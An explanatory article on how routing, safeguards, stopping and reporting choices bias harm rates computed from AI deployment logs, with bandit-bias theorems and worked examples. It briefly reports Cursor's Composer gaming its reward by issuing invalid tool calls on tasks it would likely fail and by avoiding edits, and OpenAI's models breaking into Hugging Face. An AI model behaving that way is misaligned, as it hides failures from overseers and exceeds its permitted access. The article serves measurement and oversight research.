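# Estimating AI harm rates from deployment data that the system's own choices have shaped

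## What a harm rate measures and how a system shapes its own logs

A harm rate is the share of a stated set of interactions with an AI system in which a stated harm occurs. An example is the share of last month's medical questions that a chatbot answered by recommending a dangerous dose. The set of interactions in which the harm could have occurred is called the exposure, and it is the denominator of the rate. Developers compute harm rates from deployment logs, which are a live service's records of requests, answers and what followed. They use the rates to compare models, adjust safeguards and tell the public how often harms occur. Unlike laboratory tests, the logs record real users making real requests. But the system being measured also determines much of what enters its logs. It chooses which model answers, rejects some requests and flags some sessions for review, often in response to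 harms recorded earlier.

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, trace this statistical problem to 1952 work on samples whose size depends on the data collected. Formulas meant for a fixed sample size can mislead when applied to such samples.

A hypothetical service has two models, A and B, and a router that decides which of them answers each request. At the end of each month, the router shifts traffic towards the model with fewer recorded harms per answer. The service handles 100,000 requests a month, of which 80,000 are routine and 20,000 are difficult. Model A causes harm in 0.1% of routine requests and 1% of difficult ones. Model B's rates are twice as high, at 0.2% and 2%. Nobody at the company knows these four rates, but the engineers suspect that A is stronger. At launch, they therefore set the router to send A 18,000 of the difficult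 requests and 10,000 of the routine ones. B answers the other 2,000 difficult and 70,000 routine requests.

If each model causes exactly its expected number of harms, the first month's log holds 190 harms in A's 28,000 answers and 180 in B's 72,000. A's recorded rate is 0.68% and B's is 0.25%. The router now moves traffic to B, although B is the worse model on every kind of request. The month's total was 370 harms, but it would have been 280 if A had answered everything and 560 if B had. Every entry in the log is correct, but it is a mistake to use the recorded rates to decide which model is safer.

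### From request to log entry

A request passes through several decision points before it is logged, usually starting with routing. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an automatic mode that chooses a model based on the complexity of the task and the current health and availability of the models. According to GitHub's *About Copilot auto model selection*, it reserves costly reasoning models for problems that need them and sends straightforward work to cheaper ones. The strong models therefore get the hard tasks by design, the same pattern that made A look dangerous. Some routers also learn from users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described a ChatGPT router that the company trained continuously on measured correctness, on users' preferences between responses and on when users switched models by hand.

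Safeguards can then override the router. On Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, classifiers (automated safety checks) examine each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a less capable model may answer a flagged request, the system may block it, or the conversation may pause if the user has turned off automatic switching. After a switch, the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back. A harm in the twelfth message may therefore be logged under the weaker model, which received the conversation only because the third message was flagged.

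The record of such a switch is easy to miss. In Anthropic's programming interface for Claude Fable 5, a classifier's block and the model's own refusal both appear as a "refusal", and only a separate field distinguishes them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Claude Code, the company's coding tool, noted a change of model in a separate log event and not in the answer. An analyst who read only the answers would have attributed one model's work to another.

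The rules also change over time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related switches by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Harm rates for "Fable 5 on biology" from July and September would therefore cover different questions, even if the model had not changed.

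Other decisions end the record early. A customer-service system may hand a difficult case to a person, and whatever happens next goes into that person's notes, if anywhere. A company may also stop a rollout after something goes wrong. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was delayed by some weeks. During the pause, the company added monitoring and isolated its test environments further. Astra's deployment record therefore begins later than planned and under different safeguards.

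Finally, a human reviewer or a judge (a language model that does the same job) has to label the interaction as harmful or not. On a large service, neither may get to most sessions, and which ones they reach can depend on the user's past. OpenAI applies a broader refusal rule to accounts that it assesses as higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context on those users, so two people who type the same words may get different answers and different scrutiny. Labels can also arrive late. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, so any incident rate computed during that week would have left it out.

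A model's trained behaviour can alter the record too. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, retrains its model Composer on users' responses and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two faults that resulted. Cursor at first discarded every example in which Composer issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command. Because discarded examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. A failure rate computed from the remaining examples would have fallen while the failures continued. Composer also increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the reward did not penalise code it had never written. Cursor noticed the fall in edits through monitoring and changed the reward.

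### Options, selection rules and adaptive data

Researchers model this kind of choice as a bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, learns what each one pays only by playing it, and wants to find the best one without losing much along the way. An option (an "arm" in that literature) is one of the alternatives, such as a particular model, prompt, or tool. The selection rule (a "policy") picks an option for each interaction.

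Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, start from the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the best average so far. A common variant, ε-greedy, picks at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the greedy rule. With two models and ε = 0.1, the leading model gets the next request with probability 0.95 and the other gets it with probability 0.05. Each of these probabilities is a propensity, the chance that the selection rule picks a given option for a given interaction.

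Data are adaptive when their collection depended on earlier outcomes in the same data. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that chooses among language models in production and has two modes. In one mode, the router keeps learning from the reward of whichever model it chose, so its log is adaptive. In the other, the router is frozen after its initial training. It may still send certain requests mostly to one model, but this unevenness doesn't make the log adaptive, because no outcome in the log changes a later choice.

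A system can choose between configurations of a single model. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, study language-model systems that select prompts and adapters (small add-on sets of weights) during deployment. Their main example is a coding agent. Before each task, a selector picks an instruction prompt and a version of the model. The agent then edits code and runs the task's tests, and the result influences the next choice. In ordinary deployment, the selector receives results only for the configuration it chose. The evidence consists of proofs and benchmark runs on database queries, so it shows how such a system behaves under controlled conditions but not how common it is. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* describes a field deployment in which a language model writes variants of an advertisement. The system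 shows the variants equally often in a first batch, then shifts later batches towards the likely winners and their closest challengers.

### What would have happened otherwise

None of these logs contains the result of the option that the rule passed over. Statisticians call that missing result a potential outcome. Let $Y_t(A)$ be the outcome of interaction $t$ if model A answers, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and let $Y_t(B)$ be the outcome if model B answers. When the router picks B, the log records $Y_t(B)$, and $Y_t(A)$ stays unknown. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard name for this gap, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". An engineer can replay the request on A afterwards and read its answer, but cannot learn from the replay what the user would have done with that answer.

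In *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2026), a complete log entry has four parts: the context (what the system knew about the request), the option chosen, its propensity and the outcome. Guo and Xu also point out that ordinary formulas work poorly on such entries because each choice drew on the history before it. This makes the entries depend on one another even if the potential outcomes of different requests are independent.

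Writing the outcome as $Y_t(B)$ assumes that it depends only on which configuration answers this request, not on which ones answered earlier requests. This assumption fails for the coding agent that Kim and colleagues describe, because its workspace persists between tasks. A configuration that takes over at the second task inherits its predecessor's code, and may do better or worse than if it had also handled the first task. In their controlled experiments, switching less often lowered total loss when mixed histories did damage and raised it when they helped. A harm rate for B on such a system therefore has to be reported with the configurations that produced the work B inherited.

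### Four target quantities

A target quantity is the exact rate one wants to know, for a given model, over given interactions, under given rules. "The harm rate" can refer to at least four target quantities. In the two-model service, they are as follows.

| Target quantity | Value in the example | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system as it ran | 0.37% | Nothing, if every entry has a correct label |
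| One model on all traffic | A: 0.28% (recorded 0.68%); B: 0.56% (recorded 0.25%) | A's outcomes on B's 72,000 requests, and B's on A's 28,000 |
| System without a safeguard | Unknown | Outcomes of blocked requests, had a model answered them |
| Next version | Unknown | Any outcome of the new model, and the requests it will get |

The harm rate of the whole system as it ran is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t$, where $T$ is the number of interactions and $Y_t$ is the outcome that occurred in interaction $t$. A fully labelled log gives this rate exactly, however adaptive the router was, because the calculation uses only the potential outcomes that occurred. The rate is enough to show how much harm the service did last month. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, call such a quantity descriptive and argue that its standard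 error should be zero when the data cover all visits to a website.

Someone choosing between A and B needs $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} Y_t(A)$ and the same sum for B. Abadie and colleagues call such quantities causal, and they stay uncertain even when the data cover the whole population, because only one of $Y_t(A)$ and $Y_t(B)$ is observed for each request. In the example, the router tends to send hard requests to A, which raises A's recorded harm rate to more than twice the rate it would have on all traffic and lowers B's to less than half.

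A developer who is thinking of loosening a safeguard needs to know the harm rate without it. Suppose a classifier blocked 1,000 requests and let the rest through. The log would show no harm from the blocked requests, and the answered ones would be a poor guide to what the blocked ones might have led to, because the classifier blocked the requests it flagged as dangerous. Capability scores have the same problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores from the testing company Vals AI for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the classifiers flagged, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. Neither is the score Fable 5 would get by answering every question itself. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself, but this isn't its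 score on the full set either, because the classifiers determined which tasks were left out.

The log contains no outcomes for a model's next version, so a forecast has to rely on results from an older one. The new version may also have different users and safeguards. Cursor updates Composer so often that it may have replaced a version several times by the time an analyst has calculated its harm rate.

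### Bias, variance and the interval around an estimate

An estimate can be wrong because of bias or variance. Bias is the average error over many imagined repetitions of the same procedure. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across those repetitions, and its square root, the standard error, gives the typical size of that scatter. For a share $p$ among $n$ independent interactions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. It is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

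B's recorded rate of 0.25%, from 72,000 answers, has a standard error of about 0.019 percentage points, which gives an interval from 0.21% to 0.29%. That interval excludes B's rate on all traffic, which is 0.56%. With ten times as much data, the interval would be about a third as wide but still be centered near 0.25%. This error comes only from the mix of requests B receives, so a frozen router would cause it too. Adaptive routing adds a second error. A theorem by Nie and colleagues implies that, even if all requests were alike, a rule that moves traffic away from models with more recorded harm tends to make each model's recorded harm rate too high.

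The harm rate of the whole system avoids both errors only when it describes the past. A second run of the same service, with the same rules and the same kind of users, would produce different early harms, different routing and a different total. The average over such runs is a separate quantity to estimate, and one log provides only a single draw. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, tested the standard interval method for this average by simulating 20,000 runs of 100 rounds each, with three options and two common selection rules, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling picks each option with the probability that it is currently the best. The usual test statistic did not follow its textbook distribution, and relying on that distribution can produce far more false alarms than the nominal rate allows.

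## How routing away from harm distorts each model's recorded rate

Even if every request to the two-model service were equally difficult, a router that moves traffic away from models with recorded harm would make both models' recorded harm rates too high on average.

Routing away from harm makes a new model's recorded harm rate higher than its true rate, on average over many hypothetical launches. By chance, a model may cause more harm in its first week than its true rate implies. The router then cuts its traffic, so few new answers come in to correct the record, which tends to stay too high. If the model instead causes less harm than its true rate implies, the router sends it more traffic, and the new answers tend to pull its recorded rate back up towards the true rate.

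### The theorem and its two conditions

Nie and colleagues proved this for rewards, where a higher number is better and the recorded average comes out too low. The result applies to harm if each harmless answer gets a reward of 1 and each harmful answer gets 0. If the recorded average reward is then three percentage points too low, the recorded harm rate is three points too high.

In their setting, each option has one fixed true rate, every outcome is an independent draw at that rate, and the number of rounds is set in advance. The selection rule must meet two conditions, the first of which they call Exploit. If the rule would pick A with a given record, it must also pick A with a better one, provided the other options' records, the number of answers A has given and any random numbers the rule uses stay the same. Because the two records are the same length, a rule can meet this condition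 and still favour a model that has been tried only a few times.

The second condition is Independence of Irrelevant Options. When the rule does not pick A, A's outcomes must not influence which of the other models it picks. A router choosing among A, B and C would break this condition if A and B shared a base model and the router counted A's harms against B too. With only two options, the theorem holds without this condition.

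Write $h_k$ for the true harm rate of option $k$ and $\bar Y_k$ for its recorded rate at the end. The theorem then states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_k] \ge h_k \quad \text{for every option } k,$$

with equality only if the number of answers from option $k$ doesn't depend on that option's own outcomes. The greedy rule, ε-greedy and common forms of Thompson sampling all meet the conditions. So do rules based on upper confidence bounds, which add a bonus to the record of any option with few trials.

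The proof fixes everything except A's own outcomes, including what the other models would answer and all the random numbers. This is possible because, under the second condition, the other models' histories then depend only on how often the rule has passed over A. The rule's decision to use A again therefore depends only on A's outcomes so far. Suppose that the rule with the lowest expected harm record for A, among all such rules that satisfy Exploit, collects a number of answers from A that depends on A's outcomes. Then there is a last answer whose outcome changes that number. By Exploit, a harmful outcome on that answer can't lead to more answers than a harmless one, so it leads to fewer.

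At that point, the record is above the true rate after a harmful outcome, below it after a harmless one, or both. In the first case, collecting more answers would have lowered the record. In the second, collecting fewer would have kept it low. Either change preserves Exploit and lowers the expected record, which contradicts our choice of the rule with the lowest expected record. That rule must therefore collect a fixed number of answers, which makes its expected record equal to the true rate, so no rule can have an expected record below the true rate.

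Some routers that favor models with better records still fail Exploit. For example, a router might split traffic evenly in its first month and use that month's results to set the split for the second. Halfway through the second month, a model could have a better overall record than in some alternative history but a worse first-month record, and so get less traffic. This router does meet a weaker condition, optimistic sampling, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) introduce in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* It requires that improving any single outcome of an option, with everything else unchanged, never reduces the number of times the rule picks that option, and it leads to the same conclusion as Exploit. Shin and colleagues also call the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the result holds only for an option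 and an end date fixed beforehand. Stopping early, or picking which model to report after seeing the data, can push the error the other way.

Many language-model routers fall outside both results because they read the request before choosing a model. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) describes a router that converts each query into numerical features and learns which model suits which query. With such a router, a model's outcomes don't all come from one fixed rate. If the router also uses one model's results to update its estimates for another, the second condition fails too. The theorem is then a guide to the sign of the error only within a group of similar requests for which the router keeps separate records.

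### Three answers, case by case

Nie and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the smallest example in which it has any effect. In harm terms, the router sends one request to model A and one to model B, then sends a third to the model with less recorded harm, or to A if they tie. Suppose A's true harm rate is 10% and B's is 20%. The first two answers can turn out in four ways.

| First answers | Probability | Who gives the third answer | A's average record | B's average record |
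|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmless | 72% | A (tie) | 5% | 0% |
| Only B's harmful | 18% | A | 5% | 100% |
| Only A's harmful | 8% | B | 100% | 10% |
| Both harmful | 2% | A (tie) | 55% | 100% |

The 5% in the first row is the average of A's harmless first answer and a second answer with a 10% chance of harm. Weighting each row by its probability gives an expected recorded rate of 13.6% for A and 20.8% for B.

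All of A's error comes from the third row, where its only answer was harmful, so its record stays at 100%. If A had given a second answer in that row, its record there would have averaged 55%, and its expected record over all four rows would have been exactly 10%. B's error comes from the same row, where its first answer happened to be harmless. B therefore gets another request, and its record rises from 0% to an average of 10%.

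This also gives the general formulas. The third row has probability $h_A(1-h_B)$. In that row A's record is higher than it would have been with a second answer by $(1-h_A)/2$, and B's is higher than it would have been without one by $h_B/2$. Multiplying gives

$$\text{bias}_A = \tfrac{1}{2}h_A(1-h_A)(1-h_B), \qquad \text{bias}_B = \tfrac{1}{2}h_B(1-h_B)h_A.$$

With the rates above, these errors are 3.6 and 0.8 percentage points. The safer model has the larger error, partly because ties go to it. The gap between the two models shrinks from 10 points to 7.2 in the recorded rates.

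### The covariance identity

The same bias follows from a short formula that holds for any selection rule, whether or not it meets the two conditions. Let $N_A$ be the number of answers A gives, so that $N_A\bar Y_A$ is the number of harms it causes. Each time the router picks A, the chance of harm is $h_A$, whatever happened before. The expected number of harms is therefore the true rate times the expected number of answers, or $\mathbb{E}[N_A\bar Y_A]=h_A\,\mathbb{E}[N_A]$. The covariance of two quantities is the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values, and it is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Here it equals $h_A\,\mathbb{E}[N_A]-\mathbb{E}[N_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_A]$. Rearranging gives

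$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_A]-h_A=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(N_A,\bar Y_A)}{\mathbb{E}[N_A]}.$$

Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, derived this for trials with a fixed number of patients, and Shin and colleagues extended it to studies whose end depends on the data.

In the three-answer example, A gives 1.92 answers and causes 0.192 harms on average. The covariance is 0.192 − 1.92 × 0.136, or about −0.069. Dividing by 1.92 and changing the sign gives 0.036, which matches the 3.6 points found by counting cases.

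The identity matters in practice for a company that runs the same routing procedure separately in many regions. If the company averages A's recorded rates across regions, it gets about 13.6%, however many regions there are. If it instead divides A's total harms by its total answers, the result approaches 0.192/1.92, or 10%, as the number of regions grows. The average is biased because it gives a region where A was dropped after one answer the same weight as a region where A continued. A company with only a single log from a single router can't correct the bias this way.

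The bias reverses if the company uses recorded harm to decide which model's answers to review, rather than where to route traffic. Suppose reviewers check one randomly chosen answer from each model and then a third answer from the model with more recorded harm, again with ties going to A. The covariance is now positive, so by the identity the recorded rates are too low. A's expected record is 9.1% and B's is 12.8%, although B's true rate is 20%. This happens because a model that looks bad gets more checks, which bring its record back towards the truth, while one that happened to look clean gets no further checks and keeps its clean record. The example assumes that reviewers pick answers at random within each model, since picking suspicious ones would create a separate error.

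Bowden and Trippa give a medical example of the same reversal. A trial compares two treatments on 100 patients each and recruits more if the interim difference is promising but not yet decisive. The weaker the interim difference within that range, the more patients the trial adds, so the final estimate of the difference is too high on average.

### Small samples and greedy rules

The size of the error depends mostly on how sharply the router reacts to early results. Bowden and Trippa simulated a gentle rule, randomized play-the-winner, in trials of 25 patients. The rule works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Each patient gets the treatment on a randomly drawn ball, which then goes back in. A success adds a ball for the same treatment, and a failure adds one for the other. No single outcome can rule out a treatment for later patients, and the bias was generally small.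 It was larger for the less effective treatment and grew with the difference between the two.

Greedy routing, which always picks the model with the lower recorded rate, is at the other extreme. In the three-answer example, A's first answer is harmful and B's is harmless in 8% of launches. If the router then continues forever, B's recorded rate can never reach 100%, because it always includes one harmless answer, so the router never uses A again and A's record stays at 100%. These launches alone raise A's long-run expected record by 0.08 × 0.9, or 7.2 points. The other launches can't offset this, since the router permanently stops using A only if A's record is too high. The error was 3.6 points after three answers, so more traffic has made it worse.

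Nie and colleagues found the same persistence in simulations with bell-shaped outcomes, measured in units of a single outcome's standard deviation. With two options whose true means were 0.25 apart, the greedy rule's bias was −0.29 after eight rounds and still −0.20 after 1,000. Under ε-greedy, the bias was −0.25 after eight rounds but nearly disappeared in long runs because the rule kept trying both options. Under lil' UCB, a confidence-bound rule, it was −0.26 after eight rounds. In a longer simulation of lil' UCB with three options, the best option's bias soon approached zero, while the recorded means of the two weaker options stayed too low.

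An option's bias also depends on how far apart the options are. It is largest when a few unlucky outcomes substantially change the option's future traffic. As Nie and colleagues moved the three true means further apart, the worst option's bias first grew and then shrank. They suggest that once an option is far behind, the rule will rarely pick it, whether or not its latest results were lucky.

A single log can still err in the opposite direction. In 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds with two options, the greedy rule made both options' records worse than the truth in 39% of runs and neither in 11%. For lil' UCB, the figures were 29% and 20%. An analyst who knows only that the router avoids harm therefore can't reliably correct one model's rate by subtracting a standard amount.

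Whether the error fades depends on how many answers each model ends up with. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) explain in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* that the recorded rate converges to the true rate if that number grows without limit. It isn't enough for the average number across runs to grow. In one of their examples, the first draw from the first option determines which of two options is used from then on. The expected number of draws from the first option keeps rising, but in a fixed share of runs that option is drawn only once, so the error in its recorded rate is never corrected.

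A router that shifts traffic once a month falls between these extremes. Suppose two models both have a 10% harm rate and each answers $n$ requests in the first month. In the second month, the router sends all $2n$ requests to the model with the lower recorded rate. The other model gets no new requests, so its recorded rate stays too high, by 0.56 first-month standard errors on average. The chosen model's recorded rate starts 0.56 standard errors too low on average, but the new answers shrink that error to a third of its size. Each model is equally likely to be chosen, so each one's expected recorded rate is about 0.19 standard errors too high. That bias is 0.56 percentage points if each model answers 100 requests in the first month, and 0.056 points if each answers 10,000.

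### Large samples with steady exploration

For routers that keep exploring, Wang and colleagues worked out the size of the bias. Their main case is UCB1, a confidence-bound rule. Rewritten for harm, it sends request $t$ to the model with the lowest value of

$$\bar Y - \frac{f_t}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad f_t=\sqrt{2\log t},$$

where $n$ is the number of answers the model has given so far and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The second term is the bonus for having been tried less often. It keeps the router from abandoning a model after a bad start, since a neglected model's bonus grows relative to the others' until the router tries it again.

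The effective exploration rate, as Wang and colleagues call it, controls the bias. It measures how insensitive a model's traffic is to noise in its record, and for UCB1 and similar rules it equals $f_t$. By itself, a chance fluctuation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a model's record changes its number of answers by a fraction of about $2/f_t$. A larger bonus makes traffic less sensitive to chance fluctuations, which weakens the covariance that causes the bias.

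The case of two equally harmful models shows how this works. Over time the router keeps the two values of the formula above roughly equal. Let each model's expected number of answers be $n$ after $T$ requests, and let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the chance errors in their records. Suppose A actually gives $n(1+\delta)$ answers and B gives $n(1-\delta)$. Setting the two values equal and keeping only the first-order terms gives

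$$\delta \approx \frac{\sqrt{n}\,(e_B-e_A)}{f_T}.$$

If A's recorded harm rate is too high by chance, $e_A$ is positive and A gets fewer answers. Each error has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single outcome, so the covariance of A's answer count and its recorded rate is about $-\sigma^2\sqrt{n}/f_T$. By the covariance identity, the bias is $\sigma^2/(f_T\sqrt{n})$. This matches Wang and colleagues' result for two tied options. They also justify the approximation rigorously and extend it to any number of options.

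In the general formula, if a model is one of $m$ models tied for best, its bias is about $2(1-1/m)\sigma^2/(f_T\sqrt{n})$. For a model worse than the best, the factor $(1-1/m)$ is replaced by 1. For a single best model, this leading term disappears, and the remaining bias is small enough that an analyst can treat the record as unbiased.

Suppose UCB1 divides one million interactions between two models that each have a 10% harm rate. A harm either occurs or doesn't, so $\sigma=\sqrt{0.1\times 0.9}=0.3$, and $f_T$ is about 5.26. Dividing each run's error by the standard error calculated from that run's own number of answers gives an average shift of $\frac{1}{2}\sigma/f_T$, or about 0.03 standard errors. The average error in the rate itself is about twice that, 0.06 standard errors, because runs that happen to record too much harm also have fewer answers and larger standard errors. This equals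 0.0024 percentage points, so the recorded rate would average 10.0024%, with a standard error of 0.042 points.

Measured in standard errors, the bias shrinks very slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log T}$. Going from a thousand interactions to a million reduces it by only 29%, and halving it would take a trillion. A log must therefore be extremely large before the bias is negligible next to the remaining uncertainty. The bias in percentage points falls much faster, because the standard error also shrinks as answers accumulate.

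Wang and colleagues single out equally good options as the worst case. These options receive a large share of the traffic, so an analyst would expect precise records, but the bias stays roughly proportional to the standard error. A worse model's record can be even more biased relative to its standard error. Suppose the two models' true rates are 10% and 20%. By the same formulas, UCB1 sends the worse one only about 2,800 of the million requests. Its record is too high by 0.12 points on average, which is 0.15 of its standard error and a larger fraction than in the tied case. The bias is still a smaller problem than the standard error itself, which is 0.76 points because the model gives so few answers.

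Exact ties are unlikely in practice, but Wang and colleagues conjecture that near-ties behave the same way if the difference in rates is much smaller than $f_T/\sqrt{T}$. At one million interactions, that threshold is about half a percentage point. For most serious harms, both models' rates would be below half a percent, so UCB1 would hardly distinguish them. A developer would probably shrink the bonus to make the router respond to rare harms, which would increase the bias. The formula no longer applies if the bonus is too small, and with no bonus the rule is greedy.

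### What the bias does to a test

A bias of 0.03 standard errors matters little for an ordinary interval, but it matters more for a one-sided test because it acts in one direction. Suppose a developer has promised a harm rate of no more than 10% and tests whether a model's recorded rate is significantly above that. At the 5% level, this test should give a false alarm 5% of the time when the true rate is exactly 10%. If the model is one of several equally good ones, routing away from harm makes false alarms more common. It also means that a test for whether the rate is significantly below 10% too rarely shows that a model is safer than the limit.

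In an example from Wang and colleagues with three equally good options and outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.99, the false-alarm rate of a 5% test rises to 6.8% with 1,000 rounds and about 6.6% with 10,000. The relative increase is larger for stricter tests, and with 1,000 rounds a 1% test gives false alarms nearly 1.5% of the time. But a yes-or-no harm can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the effect on harm rates is smaller. For the two models with a 10% rate and a million interactions, the same formula gives a false-alarm rate of 5.3% instead of 5%, though this is approximate because the proof assumes bell-shaped outcomes.

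In a two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, the extra false alarms on one side cancel the missing ones on the other to this order of accuracy. The usual 95% interval therefore keeps close to its stated coverage, but when it misses the true harm rate, it lies above it more often than below. Wang and colleagues also propose shifting the threshold of the one-sided test to compensate. The shift depends on $\sigma$ and on how many options are tied for best, both of which an analyst would usually have to estimate.

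### The price of a cleaner record

A developer could reduce the bias by making the router explore more, but this costs something that the bandit literature calls regret. Regret is the expected loss compared with always using the best option. For harm, it is the expected number of extra harms compared with sending every request to the safest model:

$$\text{Regret}_T=\sum_k \mathbb{E}[N_k]\,(h_k-h_{\min}).$$

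Most routing research tries to keep regret low. For UCB1 and related rules, regret grows with $f_T^2$, where $f_T$ sets how much the rule explores, while the bias, measured in standard errors, shrinks with $1/f_T$. Wang and colleagues conclude that this standardized bias multiplied by the square root of regret approaches a constant that doesn't depend on how much the rule explores. Halving the bias therefore means about four times the regret.

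With true harm rates of 10% and 20% and a million requests, UCB1 causes roughly 280 more harms than the safer model would have caused alone. Doubling the bonus would halve the bias in the worse model's recorded rate, from 0.15 to about 0.08 standard errors, but raise the number of extra harms to about 1,100. Harming some 800 more users is hard to justify for that reduction in bias. The worse model would also answer four times as many requests, which would halve the standard error of its rate. But if the aim is only to remove the bias, correcting the estimate afterwards makes more sense than changing the routing.

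The formulas above assume that the router learns the outcome of every answer. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study routers that can observe the quality of far fewer answers than there are prompts. On such a service, the number of labels determines the size of the error. If the router learned from 100 labelled answers per model and then sent every later request to the apparent winner, the loser's record would still rest on those 100 answers after a million requests.

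Even so, this error is often the smaller of the two that affect each model's rate. In the service with routine and difficult requests, the mix alone made A's recorded rate 0.40 points too high. If the router shifts traffic once, at the end of the first month, and the mix of requests stays the same, the shift can raise A's expected recorded rate by at most 0.4 standard errors. The standard error of A's first-month rate was about 0.05 points, so the increase is at most about 0.02 points. For an analyst with time for only one correction, correcting for the mix is therefore usually the better choice.

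## Pausing after an incident and reporting the safest-looking model

Recorded harm can influence routing, but a company may also halt a rollout because of it, or look at all its models' records before deciding which rate to publish. Shin and colleagues treat these as separate sources of error. In adaptive sampling, earlier outcomes affect which model answers next, as with a learning router. In adaptive stopping, they affect when data collection ends, and in adaptive choosing, they affect which model's record the analyst reports. In a companion paper, Shin and colleagues add a fourth source, rewinding, in which the analyst picks an earlier date at which to read the record after data collection has ended.

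### Finding the sign of the error

Shin and colleagues define an "optimistic" version of each rule in terms of rewards. Optimistic sampling, covered in the previous section, by itself makes the recorded reward too low on average. Stopping is optimistic if a better outcome never delays the end of data collection, and choosing is optimistic if a better outcome for an option never makes the analyst less likely to report it. If only the stopping or only the choosing is adaptive, and it is optimistic, the recorded reward is too high on average. These directions reverse for harm, so optimistic sampling alone makes recorded harm too high, while optimistic stopping or choosing alone makes it too low.

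All of this follows from one theorem, which also works for harm directly. As before, model $k$ has a fixed true harm rate $h_k$ and has given $N_k$ answers when collection ends. If the analyst reports model $k$, each of those answers counts towards the published rate with weight $1/N_k$. If the analyst reports another model, the weight is zero. Now change one of $k$'s answers from harmless to harmful and leave everything else alone. If such a change can never lower the weight, then

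$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y_k \mid k \text{ is reported}] \ge h_k,$$

and if it can never raise the weight, the inequality points the other way.

We can see why by drawing a second, independent outcome for one of $k$'s answers. When the two outcomes differ, the harmful one gets at least as much weight as the harmless one, so harm is overweighted on average. Summing over all the answers gives the theorem.

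| What the company does | Effect of one more harmful answer | Recorded harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Routes traffic away from harm | The model gives fewer answers, so each counts for more | Too high |
| Halts on harm | Collection ends sooner, so each answer counts for more | Too high |
| Halts on a clean record | Collection ends later, so each answer counts for less | Too low |
| Reports the safest-looking model | The company is less likely to report this model | Too low |
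| Reports the worst-looking model | The company is more likely to report this model | Too high |

Each row assumes that the company makes only that one decision in response to the data.

### Halting at the first harm

In the simplest example that Shin and colleagues give, an experimenter alternates between two options and stops at the first success from one of them. If "success" means harm, this is a rollout that halts at its first incident. With a true harm rate of $p$, the first harm comes at answer $n$ with probability $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and the log then shows a rate of $1/n$. The expected recorded rate is therefore

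$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\right]=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^{n-1}}{n}=\frac{p\ln(1/p)}{1-p}.$$

On average, a true rate of 1% is recorded as 4.7%, and a true rate of 0.1% as 0.7%. For a rare harm with true rate $p$, the recorded rate is too high by a factor of roughly $\ln(1/p)$, so the relative error grows as the harm gets rarer.

Most of this error comes from a few very short rollouts. At a true rate of 1%, about one rollout in ten halts within its first ten answers and so records 10% or more. Those rollouts account for about three fifths of the 4.7%. The median rollout halts at the 69th answer and records 1.4%, much closer to the true rate. Setting a maximum length changes little. If a model with a true rate of 0.1% gets at most 1,000 answers, the expected recorded rate is still 0.67%, even though 37% of such rollouts finish without any harm and record zero.

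Waiting for more harms before halting would reduce the bias. A rollout that halts at its fifth harm records a rate of about 1.25% on average when the true rate is 1%. If it halts at harm number $r$, with $r \ge 2$, the estimate $(r-1)/(N-1)$ is unbiased because it leaves out the harm that triggered the halt. But waiting for the fifth harm means allowing four more harms than necessary, which few companies would do for a better estimate. A company with many rollouts can instead pool them, as in the earlier example of regions, because total harms divided by total answers approaches $p$ as the number of rollouts grows.

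The recorded rate is misleading only when it is used to forecast what the model would do if the company resumed deployment. Confidence sequences, which a later section covers, give intervals that remain valid under this kind of stopping, but they don't remove the bias from the recorded rate.

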